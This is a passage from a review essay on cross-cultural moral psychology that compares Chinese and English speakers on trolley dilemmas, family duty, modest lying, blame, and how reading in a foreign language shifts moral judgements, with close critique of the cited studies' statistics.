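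The results are less useful for comparing levels of acceptance, because Bago and colleagues mostly compare clusters of countries. Their Eastern cluster contains China and Japan, but also Pakistan, Iran and North Macedonia, and they place Singapore in the Western cluster. China supplied 43% of the Eastern participants. On a questionnaire about harming people for the greater good, Eastern participants averaged 3.40 on a seven-point scale, only slightly lower than the Western average of 3.50. One item asked whether it is right to harm an innocent person when this is necessary to help several others.

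### Self-driving cars

In the main part of the Moral Machine website, visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups of people it would kill. The groups differed in nine ways, including their number, their age and whether they were passengers or pedestrians. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed almost 40 million of these choices in *The Moral Machine experiment*, and other researchers have since put the same scenarios to language models.

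Awad and his co-authors then grouped 130 countries by their preferences into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. People there had a much weaker preference for saving the young over the old. The study also found that people in collectivist countries, which put more emphasis on the group, had a weaker preference for saving the larger number than people in individualist countries did.

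Translation is unlikely to have produced the clusters. The website showed each choice as a pair of pictures, and visitors could open a written description. When Awad and colleagues analysed only visitors who had relied on the pictures, they found the same clusters.

South China Morning Post's *People in China want self-driving cars to protect passengers first* reports that participants in China were more likely than people in Western countries to save passengers at the expense of pedestrians. This tendency seems specific to China rather than common to the East, because the research team found that people in all three clusters of countries weakly preferred to save pedestrians, to about the same extent. Another South China Morning Post article reports that people in China, Japan and South Korea gave less weight to the number of lives saved than people in Britain, France and Israel.

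The second article also describes the Chinese as likely to spare the old over the young, but the research paper supports a weaker claim. Worldwide, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, so a population could have a much weaker preference for the young than average and still favour them.

### Judging and acting

The London train study only partly supports the conclusion of Gold and colleagues that Chinese and British people differ mainly in what they would do. The groups in London differed more in their willingness to act than in the approval they expected, but participants never gave their own opinion of whether the act was acceptable. The Chinese participants may have judged it more harshly than the English ones, and the study would not have detected this.

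The statistical evidence in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* is also weaker than the headline suggests. Averaged over both questions and all the scenarios, the English and Chinese participants did not differ significantly (p = 0.075). The evidence for a cultural difference comes from two contrasts, one between acting and expected approval and one between the two kinds of scenario. The gap between the groups was *d* = 0.31 in the side-track scenarios but only 0.07 in the footbridge scenarios. According to one sentence in the results section, the Chinese participants favoured the side-track sacrifice more than the English participants did. This must be a mistake, because the researchers state the opposite in their abstract and discussion.

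Other studies did find a gap in judgement. In Tännsjö and Ahlenius's survey, which used questions about what one should or may do, the American and Chinese participants were 29 points apart on the switch case. The website visitors in 42 countries also answered a "should" question, and approval in mainland China was low compared with other countries. In the orphan experiment, the Chinese participants rated switching as less right than the British participants did. In the study with no significant result, the approval rate was still about ten points lower among the Hong Kong students than among the Princeton students.

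The Chinese wording may help explain the agreement on "morally wrong" in the second Leicester experiment. If the translators used a phrase built on *daode*, some students may have answered "no" because it was the wrong word for a killing, as many of the Beijing students did when they sorted acts. But participants also rated how right or wrong it would be to act, without the word "morally". In the train case, the average ratings were nearly identical (4.18 for the British and 4.31 for the Chinese, out of 7). In the orphan case, the Chinese ratings were significantly lower, at 4.07 compared with 4.89 for the British. Wording therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the two groups' judgements differ in some cases but not in others.

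In 2023 Natalie Gold reviewed 14 cross-cultural studies and found the evidence limited and mixed, but thought it plausible that judgements differ. That still seems right. Mainland Chinese participants are probably less inclined than Americans or Britons both to endorse sacrificing one person to save several and to do it themselves. The size of the difference is much less certain. On the switch case, estimates range from 12 points among the Leicester students, which could be due to chance, to 29 points in the random samples, where the questions did not match.

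### Fate

Gold and colleagues suggest that Chinese participants may be less willing to act because of a belief in fate, which they trace to Taoism and its ideal of *wu-wei*, or letting events take their natural course. To test this, they asked participants in the second experiment to rate their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. The Chinese participants agreed more that things should run their natural course (4.82 against 3.83), that it is best not to interfere with the course of events (4.49 against 3.37), and that they believed in fate (4.66 against 3.72). People with higher combined agreement across the three statements were less willing to act (correlation −0.32).

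This is weaker support than it appears. The statement about not interfering correlated most strongly with refusing to act (−0.35), but it nearly restates the refusal, and participants read it just after they had refused. The statement "I believe in fate" tests the idea most directly, but its correlation was only −0.18 and not significant. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that agreement with the statement about not interfering could account for about a quarter of the gap in willingness to act, and belief in fate for less than a tenth, if the correlations are taken at face value.

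The researchers also gave participants a 20-item questionnaire about whether they or outside forces control what happens to them. General fatalism should affect these scores, but the British and Chinese scores were almost the same (71.5 and 70.9).

Fate plays a somewhat larger role in participants' own reasons, at least when lives are at stake. Of the 16 Chinese participants who would not divert the train, five mentioned destiny, fate or nature, making this the most common reason. Three of those five added that five lives are not evidently worth more than one, which is a moral objection unrelated to fate. In the orphan scenario, only one of the 12 who refused mentioned destiny. In the game show, where the gap between the groups was largest, 12 of the 29 Chinese participants who refused wrote either that nothing serious was at stake or that it was only a game show.

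A better test would use a case where doing nothing breaks a moral rule, such as Gawronski and Ng's story of a falling man whose arm the reader can grab. Chinese participants should be less likely than English-speaking participants to grab it if they prefer not to interfere, but at least as likely if they mainly object to killing.

### Having no right to intervene

Some participants refused because they thought the decision was not theirs to make. In the game show, six of the 29 Chinese refusers gave this reason, compared with one of the 20 British refusers. If all seven had pressed the button, the gap between the groups would have fallen from 30 points to 19. In the train case, three of the 16 Chinese refusers gave this reason. The London researchers describe it as the most common Chinese reason in the side-track case, but fate was the most common in the Leicester data.

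The British participants' reasons may not be so different from the Chinese participants' reasons. Six of the 13 British participants who would not divert the train mentioned responsibility, and one wrote that they did not want the responsibility for someone's death. Someone who doesn't want to make the decision and someone who thinks they have no authority to make it might both leave the lever alone, although the second is making a claim about what anyone in that position may do. It is a little odd, then, that the Chinese participants were no more likely than the British participants to call acting morally wrong.

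Participants gave their reasons after making their choices, so some may be rationalisations. An experimenter could test this by changing the participant's role in the story. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the trolley's driver has a special responsibility that a passenger lacks. If Chinese participants hold back because they think they lack the authority to act, telling them that the railway has put them in charge of the switch should increase their willingness to use it more than it does for British participants.

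Reluctance to interfere, whether from fatalism or a lack of authority, explains the website data less well. Visitors to Moral Machine judged what "the man in blue" should do or which people a car should hit, so they were not deciding whether to act themselves. Approval of sacrificing one person in the trolley cases was still at the low end in mainland China, and people there reportedly gave less weight to numbers in the car cases too. Someone who believes that bystanders should not interfere may think the same about the man in blue. That belief is harder to apply to the car, because somebody has to decide in advance what it will do.

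### Relational mobility

Awad and colleagues propose an explanation based on relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. The explanation is not specific to China. Where relational mobility is low, people keep the same friends and partners for life and have few chances to replace them, so offending them has worse consequences. Earlier experiments found that people who endorse sacrifice in trolley problems seem less trustworthy to others and are less attractive as partners. In a society with low relational mobility, it may therefore be safer not to express this view, and over time perhaps not to hold it.

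Across the 23 countries with relational mobility scores, those scores correlated with endorsing sacrifice at 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. The association held after the researchers adjusted for national wealth, religiosity and individualism. It was stronger within Asia, reaching 0.95 for the switch.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reported statistics imply that it rests on only six Asian countries. For the loop case, the confidence interval for Asia runs from 0.05 to 0.98, so the data are consistent with almost any positive correlation. A pattern across countries also need not hold among the people within them. Participants did not report how easily they could make new friends, so the data cannot show that those who would find it hardest are the ones who reject sacrifice.

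Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the proposed mechanism also has a gap. They assume that endorsing sacrifice makes a bad impression everywhere, but the experiments on trustworthiness took place in Western societies, where relational mobility is high. One could even predict the opposite pattern, because people who can easily change partners have to compete to be chosen, which might make them more careful about seeming untrustworthy.

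### Collectivism and other people's opinions

The results give little support to the broader idea that Chinese people reject sacrifice because their culture is more collectivist, since collectivism could also have the opposite effect. Before collecting their data, Moore and colleagues pointed out that people who see themselves as part of a group might be more willing to give up one member for the rest. They also considered a separate possibility, that Asian participants rely more on intuition and so would disapprove more of killing someone directly.

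The data are also mixed. The car study linked individualism to saving the larger number, but Bago and colleagues found no evidence that people in more collectivist countries were less accepting of sacrifice. Their measure is puzzling, though, because it scores countries by their distance from the United States in collectivism and gives Britain and China exactly the same score. They did find that people who agreed more with statements such as "Winning is everything" were more accepting of sacrifice. The effect was small, with each extra point of agreement on a nine-point scale associated with a rise of no more than 0.15 points in acceptability, also on a nine-point scale.

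The London researchers have a narrower suspicion, that Chinese participants give more weight to disapproval, and they use it to explain the small gap in the footbridge scenarios too. They argue that pushing a man arouses strong emotion in everyone, but that only Chinese participants also feel torn in the side-track scenarios, because they anticipate blame and regret.

Moore and colleagues' data count somewhat against this second step. They used the proportion of very slow answers to estimate how much conflict students felt, and found more conflict when the killing was direct than when it was indirect. If Chinese participants were also torn over indirect killing, this difference should have been smaller in Hong Kong than at Princeton, but it was about as large. A simpler explanation for the small footbridge gap in London may be that few people in either group were willing to push, which left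 less room for the groups to differ. The gap was larger between the random samples of Americans and Chinese, which were 17 points apart on the footbridge.

The London data could already test the idea about disapproval, because each participant estimated both how many people would accept the act and how likely they themselves would be to do it. If Chinese participants give more weight to other people's disapproval, the link between expecting disapproval and being less willing to act should be stronger among them than among the English participants.

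## Family, honesty and responsibility

Trolley problems involve strangers and don't raise questions of honesty. Most moral decisions are about everyday matters, such as whether to help with a parent's rent, whether to take credit for a good deed, or how angry to be with a colleague who made a mistake. English and Chinese speakers could agree about trolley problems and disagree about these decisions, or the reverse.

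Everyday cases also leave readers to fill in many of the facts from their own experience, whereas the trolley story specifies that the lever works and that five people will otherwise die. Suppose two people believe that nobody should let their parents go hungry, and both hear about a son who sends no money home. If one assumes that the parents have a pension and the other assumes that they don't, their verdicts will differ even though they share a principle. To find a difference in principle, a researcher has to state such facts in the story or ask participants what they assumed.

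### Duties to parents

Filial piety (*xiao*, 孝) is the duty to respect, care for and be loyal to one's parents. *Recognition for Positive Behavior as a Critical Youth Development Construct* describes it as a respectful and obliging attitude towards family elders, under which children should look after and obey their parents. A person can do one without the other. For example, a daughter may pay for her father's nursing but ignore his opinion of her husband.

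The best-known text on how far this loyalty goes is passage 13.18 of the *Analects*, the collection of sayings attributed to Confucius and his followers. The Duke of She, a local governor, tells Confucius about a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that upright people where he comes from are different. He says that fathers and sons there conceal each other's misconduct, and that uprightness is found in doing so.

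Confucius claims that covering for a father is part of being upright, not an exception to it. He does not explain how far this goes, so a reader could accept his answer about a stolen sheep and still think that a son should report a murder. The verb translated as "conceal", *yin* (隱), can also be read as merely keeping quiet.

In a similar scene in Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates is astonished to meet a man who is prosecuting his own father over the death of a labourer. Neither text is evidence of what Chinese or English speakers think now. To find out, researchers would have to ask both groups about a relative and a stranger who had done the same thing.

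Suppose 90% of an English-speaking group would report a stranger for theft and 50% would report their father, while the figures in a Chinese-speaking group are 60% and 20%. The Chinese speakers are less willing to report their fathers, but the family tie lowers reporting by 40 percentage points in both groups. The groups differ in their general willingness to go to the police, which may depend on how harshly they expect the police to treat a thief. Researchers who asked only about fathers would mistake this for a difference in family loyalty.

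There is little experimental evidence about family duty. In *What are the differences in moral psychology between Chinese and Western cultural contexts?*, Hu, Yu and Peng (2022) describe experimental work on Chinese moral psychology as notably limited and still preliminary. Kaiping Peng and Li Liu's Beijing research linked traditional views to putting relationships first, but it had no English-speaking group and concerned personal ties in general rather than family in particular. As an example of the kind of choice involved, Sixth Tone describes a woman who can get to her best friend's wedding only by taking a train ticket that a stranger has dropped.

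Two of Peng and Liu's results were null. Students who held more modern views, for example that divorce may be a way out of a painful marriage, did not give more weight to justice, meaning individual rights and autonomy. Showing students images of traditional culture, of modern China or of neither before a series of trolley problems also had no effect on their answers. The second result is weak evidence about culture, because looking at a few pictures is very different from growing up in a culture.

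The sorting task described earlier comes closest to a direct comparison. The Beijing students were far more likely to call disrespect to one's parents *bu daode* than the Canadian and Australian students were to call it immoral. But the students did not say what they would give up for their parents, and someone who calls disrespect "wrong, but not immoral" may still stay up all night to care for a sick mother.

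Psychologists also disagree about how much family duties limit personal choice. Science News' *Morality Play* describes studies in which Charles Helwig found that Chinese children understand autonomy, a sense of control over their own acts. Shinobu Kitayama accepts this but argues that collective values still dominate the children's lives, and that people in Asia put the duties of their roles first. Evidence that children understand autonomy can't settle this dispute, which is about whether a parent's wishes or the child's own take priority when they conflict.

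Generations in China may also see family duties differently, even if they share the same principles. In *Instrumental lying by parents in the US and China*, Heyman, Hsu and colleagues (2013) surveyed 85 Chinese parents, who had 1.2 children on average, and 114 American parents, who had 2.2. An only child can't leave a parent's care to a brother or sister. Younger people in China might therefore judge neglect of a parent more harshly than their grandparents did, because nobody else will step in, or more leniently, because the burden is heavier. Researchers who compare the generations need to state in the story whether there are siblings, as well as whether there is a pension.

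### Lies told out of modesty

Researchers have compared judgements of honesty much more directly. In *Chinese and Canadian children's evaluations of lying and truth telling* (1997), Lee, Cameron and colleagues gave four short stories to children aged seven, nine and eleven. According to tutor2u's study notes, *Lee et al. (1997)*, the Chinese group had 120 children, 40 of each age. In two stories a child does something good, and in the other two something bad. A teacher then asks who did it, and the child either lies or tells the truth. The participants judged both the deed and the answer.

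When the child in the story had done something bad, both the Chinese and the Canadian children approved of telling the truth and disapproved of lying. When the child had done something good, the Chinese children judged denying it more favourably, and admitting it less favourably, than the Canadian children did. Lee and colleagues attribute this difference to the importance of modesty in Chinese culture.

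The team later added children from Taiwan, whose schools and government are very different from the mainland's, and found the same pattern. In both places, older children thought better of lying about a good deed, and worse of admitting it, than younger children did. Canadian children of every age disapproved of the lie and approved of the truth. So mainland schooling alone can't explain the result.

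Adults show a similar contrast. Fu, Lee and colleagues (2001) found that Chinese adults rated false denials of a good deed positively and honest admissions negatively. Unlike the Canadian adults, they did not classify the denials as lies. Most of the children in the Taiwan study, both Chinese and Canadian, had identified lies as lies.

Whether people count the denial as a lie affects what the two groups disagree about. A child who calls it a lie but still approves of it is making an exception to the rule against lying, while an adult who doesn't count it as a lie can keep the rule without exceptions. When a host who has cooked all afternoon tells her guests that it was no trouble, few English speakers would call her a liar. The Chinese adults may be treating the denial of a good deed as the same kind of courtesy.

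The groups may also expect different consequences from admitting a good deed. If classmates are likely to hear "I did it" as boasting, the child who says it loses some goodwill, while a denial harms nobody. A Canadian child who expected the same reaction might recommend the same denial. To test this, a researcher could state in the story how the classmates react and see whether the Chinese and Canadian ratings move closer together.

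### Do Chinese children still prefer the modest liar?

A more recent study, *When Honesty Meets Modesty* (Ma, Chen and Yik, 2026), shows that people's understanding of modesty matters, but also raises doubts about how far Chinese approval of modest lies extends. The researchers told 97 children and 49 college students in a Chinese city about two characters who had each answered two of four questions correctly. In the first story, everyone else in the class had got all four right. One character reported the score truthfully, while the other claimed a perfect score. Participants preferred the truth-teller.

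In the second story, the rest of the class had answered every question wrong, and the liar claimed to have done the same. *When Honesty Meets Modesty* treats this as a lie in line with Chinese modesty because it plays down an achievement. Participants still preferred the truth-teller overall, but less strongly if they correctly identified the liar as more modest. A third study with new participants supported the same conclusion.

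This result may differ from the earlier finding that Chinese children and adults approve of modest lies because the studies asked different questions. Ma and colleagues asked participants which of two people was friendlier, which was more capable and which they would tell a secret. The 1997 participants had rated an answer given to a teacher. Someone can approve of a modest denial and still prefer to confide in a person who always tells the truth. Playing down a test score may also seem less admirable than refusing credit for helping someone.

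Attitudes may also have changed in the 29 years between the studies, though mainland schools still teach modesty. Ma and colleagues describe an official third-grade textbook that includes a parable about the dangers of boasting. Because the studies also used different stories and questions, comparing them can't show why their results differ. Giving today's children the 1997 stories would help separate these explanations.

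Participants who recognised modesty tended to care less about the lie, which fits the idea that people judge the same words differently because they interpret them differently. This is only a correlation, though. The researchers did not assign anyone to recognise modesty, and the participants who did may have differed in other ways.

The contrast with North America is also partly one of degree. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of how people react to generosity, describes a comparison in which both Chinese and Canadian children became more inclined to avoid praise as they got older, though the change was larger among the Chinese children. In another study it describes, both Japanese and American children approved more of modest liars as they got older, but only the Japanese children tended to disapprove of a child who truthfully accepted the praise.

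### Lies for a group and lies to children

Chinese and Canadian children also judge lies differently depending on whom they help. In a 2007 study that Heyman and colleagues summarise, Chinese children aged 7 to 11 were more likely to disapprove of a lie that helped a particular person than of one that helped a group. Canadian children of the same ages showed the reverse pattern.

The children may have judged differently because they made different assumptions about the people outside the group, rather than because they held different principles. A lie that helps one's class win a competition cheats the other classes, so a child who thinks about them has a reason to condemn it however much she values her own class. Researchers could control for this by stating in the story that nobody outside the group loses anything.

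In their own survey, Heyman and colleagues asked parents about 16 lies that a parent might tell to make a child obey, such as a false threat to leave the child behind or call the police. The parents said whether they had told their children anything similar, and rated how acceptable each lie was from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). They also rated four lies told by children, such as blaming the cat for missing cookies.

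| Measure | American parents | Chinese parents |
|---|---|---|
| Had told at least one lie to make a child obey | 84% | 98% |
| Kinds of such lies told, out of four | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Approval of parents' lies to make a child obey | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Approval of untrue statements about the tooth fairy and similar characters | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Approval of lies told by children | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The Chinese parents were more tolerant of lies parents tell to make children obey, and less tolerant of children's lies and of parents' stories about the tooth fairy, so neither group was simply more honest. All four numerical differences are statistically significant. The difference in approval of parents' lies to gain obedience is roughly *d* = 0.57, calculated from the published test statistic. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random Chinese parent would be more approving of these lies than a random American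 parent about 66% of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they told children untrue things to make them happy, such as praising terrible piano playing.

The samples differed in education, but this probably doesn't explain why the Chinese parents told more lies. Only 29% of the Chinese parents had a college degree, compared with 77% of the Americans. In China, graduates reported more kinds of lies than other parents (3.88 against 3.15), while education made no difference in the United States. So a Chinese sample with more graduates would probably have reported even more lying. The sex ratios differed too, but mothers and fathers in each country answered alike.

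Differences in belief could explain some of the gap in approval. One of the lies was that a child who doesn't finish dinner will get pimples all over their face, and the researchers deliberately included some statements with a basis in folk belief. A parent who thinks the warning is at least partly true can approve of it without approving of lying. Parents may also disagree about whether a false threat works or frightens the child. Heyman and colleagues mention the emphasis on obedience and respect in East Asia, but did not measure how much their participants valued obedience.

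*Children's Cost-Benefit Assessment of Lies Across Three Cultures* found that Samoan children tended to rate lies more negatively than both Chinese and American children did, and distinguished less between different kinds of lie. Judgements in other countries can therefore fall outside the range between China and the United States.

### Intention and blame

When someone causes harm, people consider what that person meant to do. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the weight people give to a person's state of mind varies between judgements of wrongness, blame and punishment, between cultures, and between relatives and strangers. Findings from a comparison of English and Chinese speakers on blame may therefore not hold for punishment.

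Plaks, Fortune and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Culture and Gender on Judgments of Intent and Responsibility*, compared 156 students in Toronto with 203 at a university in Jilin, in north-east China. Each student read one version of a story about Barbara, who plans to poison her husband John at a restaurant. The researchers separated two kinds of intent. *Distal intent* means having the goal, John's death, in mind at the critical moment. *Proximal intent* means performing the fatal act deliberately and with control. The four versions were:

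- **Both present:** Barbara is thinking about killing John as she carries out the poisoning, and the poison kills him.
- **Mainly distal:** She is thinking about killing him, but he dies of an allergy to another dish.
- **Mainly proximal:** She deliberately pours the poison that kills him, but the goal of killing him is not prominent in her mind at that moment.
- **Neither prominent:** She is not thinking about killing him, and does not cause his death on purpose.

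The students rated Barbara from 0 to 5 on moral responsibility, intention, blame and how negatively people should judge her, and the researchers averaged the four ratings. Across the two groups, the average was 4.38 when both kinds of intent (a goal and deliberate control) were present, 3.98 when only one was prominent and 2.94 when neither was. When the goal was more prominent, as in the allergy version, the Canadians held Barbara more responsible than the Chinese students did. If anything, this difference reversed when deliberate control was more prominent.

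The Canadians were also harsher overall. Plaks and colleagues report an effect size of 0.50 for this difference, on a measure where 1 would mean that culture explained all the variation not due to the other factors. The decimal point is probably misplaced, because the test statistic printed beside that figure implies about 0.05, which is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.45. The two results showing that culture changed the effect of intent were smaller, at 0.03 and 0.02 on the same measure.

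Women made up 63% of the Canadian group and 22% of the Chinese group. This imbalance probably made the measured cultural difference smaller. In two further studies, American men gave more weight to the goal and American women gave more to deliberate control. If the same is true in China, the mostly male Chinese group should have answered more like the Canadians than a balanced group would have. Over a quarter of the Toronto students were of East Asian background.

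Averaging the four ratings creates a different problem, because it combines descriptions of what Barbara did ("How intentional was Barbara's action?") with moral judgements ("How much blame goes to Barbara?"). The Chinese students may have thought that a death from an allergy was less intentional, and blamed her less for that reason. Or they may have agreed with the Canadians about her intention but thought that it mattered less. We can't tell which from the average. Plaks and colleagues suggest that North Americans are more inclined to see an action as a choice aimed at an outcome, while people in East and South Asia see it more as a response to roles and circumstances. That would also be a difference in how people understand actions, and both groups could still hold the same principle about blame.

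### Circumstances and punishment

Suppose a driver on his second shift in a row hits a cyclist. Two people may disagree about the facts, with one thinking that his employer's rota caused the accident and the other that he was careless. They may also disagree about blame, and whether exhaustion would excuse him if it were the cause.

Feinberg, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *A World of Blame to Go Around*, start from a puzzle about these two steps. Earlier research had found that people in collectivist cultures more often explain behaviour by external causes, which should make them more lenient, yet many of these cultures have strict systems of punishment. *Not That Important Why You Did It* cites Feinberg and colleagues and another study as showing that people in such cultures assign more blame and punish more severely. It proposes that cultures differ in how much the cause of an act affects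 how people assign blame and punishment. If so, two people could agree that the driver was exhausted and still disagree about what he deserves, which would be a difference in principle.

These results seem to conflict with the Barbara study, in which the Canadians judged more harshly. The questions and the cases differ, and a planned murder is hard to blame on circumstances. Still, it is too simple to say that Chinese speakers blame people either more or less than English speakers do.

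People who agree that somebody deserves punishment can also disagree about who may carry it out. In *Cultural universals and cultural differences in metanorms about peer punishment*, students in eight countries watched an animation in which someone takes too much from a shared resource and is punished by either one peer or the whole group. In every country, including China, students thought punishment was more appropriate when it came from the whole group. Students in three Western countries and Japan had a relatively negative view of those who punished, while students in China, Russia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates viewed them more neutrally.

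## When a difference in answers is a difference in morals

Two groups with the same moral views can answer a question differently. One group may be reading it in a foreign language, or in a translation that uses a stronger word. It may also avoid the ends of a rating scale, or be younger. The same causes can also hide a real disagreement. A gap between English and Chinese speakers is therefore evidence of a moral difference only to the extent that these other causes can't explain it.

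### Reading a dilemma in a foreign language

People are more willing to push the man off the footbridge when they read the case in a language they learned later in life. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel to read the case in their native language or a foreign one. Of those who read it in their native language, 20% would push the man, compared with 33% of those who read it in a foreign language. None of the Koreans who read it in Korean would push him, while 7.5% of those who read it in English would, which is only about three people.

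A second experiment used 725 students, some of them native Spanish speakers who had learned English and the rest native English speakers who had learned Spanish. 18% would push the man when they read in their native language, compared with 44% when they read in the foreign one. The switch case showed no such effect, with 81% willing to divert the train in the native language and 80% in the foreign one.

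Guessing by students who struggled with the language can't explain this. Guessing moves any percentage towards 50. About four in five students would have had to guess to raise 18% to 44%, and that would also have lowered the figure for the switch case from 81% to about 56%.

The design also separates the effect of using a foreign language from anything specific to English or Spanish, such as the wording or the culture that a language brings to mind. The table shows the share of participants who would push the man.

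| | Reading in English | Reading in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 18% | 40% |
| Native Spanish speakers | 47% | 19% |

Suppose reading in a foreign language adds *f* percentage points, and reading in English rather than Spanish adds *w*. For native Spanish speakers, moving from Spanish to English adds both, so *w* + *f* = 47 − 19 = 28. For native English speakers, the same move adds *w* but takes away *f*, so *w* − *f* = 18 − 40 = −22. Solving gives *w* = 3 and *f* = 25. If each effect is about equally large in both groups, nearly all of the change comes from reading in a foreign language.

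The exact figure of 25 points is less certain. Everyone in a classroom read the cases in the same language, so differences between classes could have made the effect look larger or smaller than it is.

### How large the effect is for Chinese speakers

Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, repeated the test with 152 students at three universities in China. Of those who read the footbridge case in Chinese, 9.7% approved of pushing the man, compared with 22.2% of those who read it in English. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). In the switch case, which made the reader the trolley's driver, approval was 57% in both languages.

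Of the Italian students who read the same cases in Italian, 13% approved of the push and 54% of the switch, almost the same as the Chinese students who read them in Chinese. Approval of the push therefore depended more on whether Chinese students read in Chinese or English than on whether students were Chinese or Italian.

Later studies have mostly found a smaller effect than Costa and colleagues did in their second experiment. In *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) pooled 97 results from 19 papers and found an average effect of 0.23, measured in *g*, which is *d* corrected for small samples. The average was 0.32 for personal dilemmas such as the footbridge, in which the agent harms the victim directly, and 0.11 for impersonal ones such as the switch. The abstract reports no effect for impersonal dilemmas, but the p-value in the table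 is 0.008, so "a very small effect" is more accurate. For stories about everyday conduct the average was 0.12, which could be due to chance. Gawronski and Ng cite a different meta-analysis that found an effect only for personal dilemmas, and that effect was below the conventional threshold for "small".

The evidence on Chinese speakers is especially uneven. Zhu and colleagues had eight estimates for personal dilemmas in which the two languages belonged to different families, six of them from Chinese participants. The eight estimates range from −0.82 to 1.18 and average 0.375, with a confidence interval (−0.11 to 0.86) that includes zero. The two largest come from experiments with 70 and 62 people in Chinese master's theses. Two more come from Geipel's students, who answered the footbridge question twice. The effect was 0.33 for their yes-or-no answers and 0.96 for their answers on a seven-point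 scale. Yuen-Lai Chan and others gave 39 dilemmas to 144 Chinese-English bilinguals and found an average effect of only 0.14.

It is also unclear who shows the effect. In Costa's second experiment, a foreign language raised willingness to push by 32 points among the less fluent students and by 20 among the more fluent. Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, pooled the published studies and found that the effect depended on how similar the two languages were, not on fluency, but Zhu and colleagues found no difference between related and unrelated languages. *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable* cites another meta-analysis, in which the effect shrank as people's reading ability in the foreign language improved.

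For people who grew up with two languages, neither may count as foreign. Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023), in *Meanness trumps language*, gave 16 dilemmas to 52 students who had spoken Catalan and Spanish since childhood, half in each language, and found no effect of language. But *Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals* reports that such people's dominant language still influences their answers. In *Foreign to whom?*, a study of 196 Italian-English bilinguals, language experience affected judgements in only some dilemmas. A Singaporean who reads a dilemma in Mandarin could therefore be answering in a native language, a foreign one or something in between.

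### Why a foreign language changes the answer

Costa and colleagues think a foreign language weakens emotion. Pushing a man to his death is horrible to imagine, and if the words carry less feeling, the number of lives saved may count for more. Flipping a switch is less upsetting, so a foreign language has less emotion to weaken.

To test this, Geipel and colleagues asked the students in China how upset, worried and sad each case had made them. Students who read in English were less distressed (4.88 against 5.38 on a seven-point scale). But distress fell about equally for both cases, while only the footbridge judgements changed. Controlling for distress barely changed the estimated effect of language on those judgements, from 1.41 points to 1.40. The students even found the switch case more distressing than the footbridge. These results count against the emotional explanation but do not refute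 it, because the students rated their feelings only after judging and may not have reported them accurately.

Geipel and colleagues propose instead that moral rules come to mind less easily in a foreign language. Children learn rules against pushing people and keeping lost property through their first language, but they learn no rule against flipping switches. People also recall memories more easily in the language in which they formed them. Geipel and colleagues report that German speakers found it more acceptable to keep the cash from a rich stranger's wallet when they read the case in English (2.42 against 1.90 on a seven-point scale), even though keeping the cash involves no violence. Language made no significant difference to the same people's judgements about smothering a crying baby to save a group hiding from soldiers. Geipel and colleagues suggest that this is because the baby would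 die anyway.

That contrast is weak evidence, because the gap between the languages was nearly the same for the baby (0.45 points) and the wallet (0.52), and a direct test found no sign that the effect varied between the cases. The wallet result does suggest that the effect isn't limited to violent acts.

A third possibility is that readers take in less of the story because reading in a foreign language is hard. They should then respond less to everything in it, including the lives at stake and the rule against killing. Białek, Paruzel-Czachura and Gawronski reported roughly this pattern in 2019, using dilemmas that varied the consequences and the moral rule separately. Gawronski and Ng suggest that a foreign language may affect judgement in several distinct ways. If some of these effects cancel out, the average effect could be small even though the separate effects are larger.

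Inattention is harder to defend as an explanation for the difference between languages. Costa and colleagues gave students three reasoning problems, and 60% of those using a foreign language solved at least one, compared with 47% of those using their native language. Students in Geipel's study in China were equally sensible in both languages when choosing between a train and an unreliable bus to get to a meeting.

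Other findings fit more than one explanation. In *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, people were less confident in their choices when they used a foreign language (5.28 against 5.66). Weaker feelings, half-remembered rules or harder reading could each explain this. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* reports a similar shift for regional languages. Neither the emotional nor the rule-based account easily explains that shift, because many people learn a regional language at home as children. *Language Nativeness Modulates Physiological Responses to Moral vs. Immoral Concepts*, a study of Chinese-English bilinguals, describes the cause as unsettled, which still seems fair.

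In *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, Agarwal et al. (2024) ask whether language models also show such an effect, even though they don't learn a first language in childhood as people do.

### Testing Chinese participants in English

Testing Chinese participants in English probably understates how much their judgements of the footbridge dilemma differ from those of English speakers. In Tännsjö and Ahlenius's survey, 39% of Americans and 22% of Chinese participants favoured pushing the man. If reading in English had added the 12.5 points that Geipel and colleagues found, the Chinese figure would have been 34.5%, and the gap would have shrunk from 17 points to 4.5. A study with a small sample would not have detected a gap of that size.

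Answers to the switch case are safer to compare, since a foreign language hardly changes them. Language therefore probably doesn't explain why the Chinese immigrants in John Mikhail's experiment answered like other participants. Their experience of living in America is a more likely explanation. When Gold and colleagues tested Chinese students in English on the orphans' meals, the students were less willing to act than the British, even though a foreign language usually makes people more willing.

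Testing everyone in their first language avoids the problem, but many people in China grow up speaking Cantonese, Shanghainese or another regional language and learn Mandarin at school. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* accepted participants with any Chinese language as their first language but presented its scenarios in Mandarin. If some participants were reading in a second language, the true gap may be slightly larger than the measured one.

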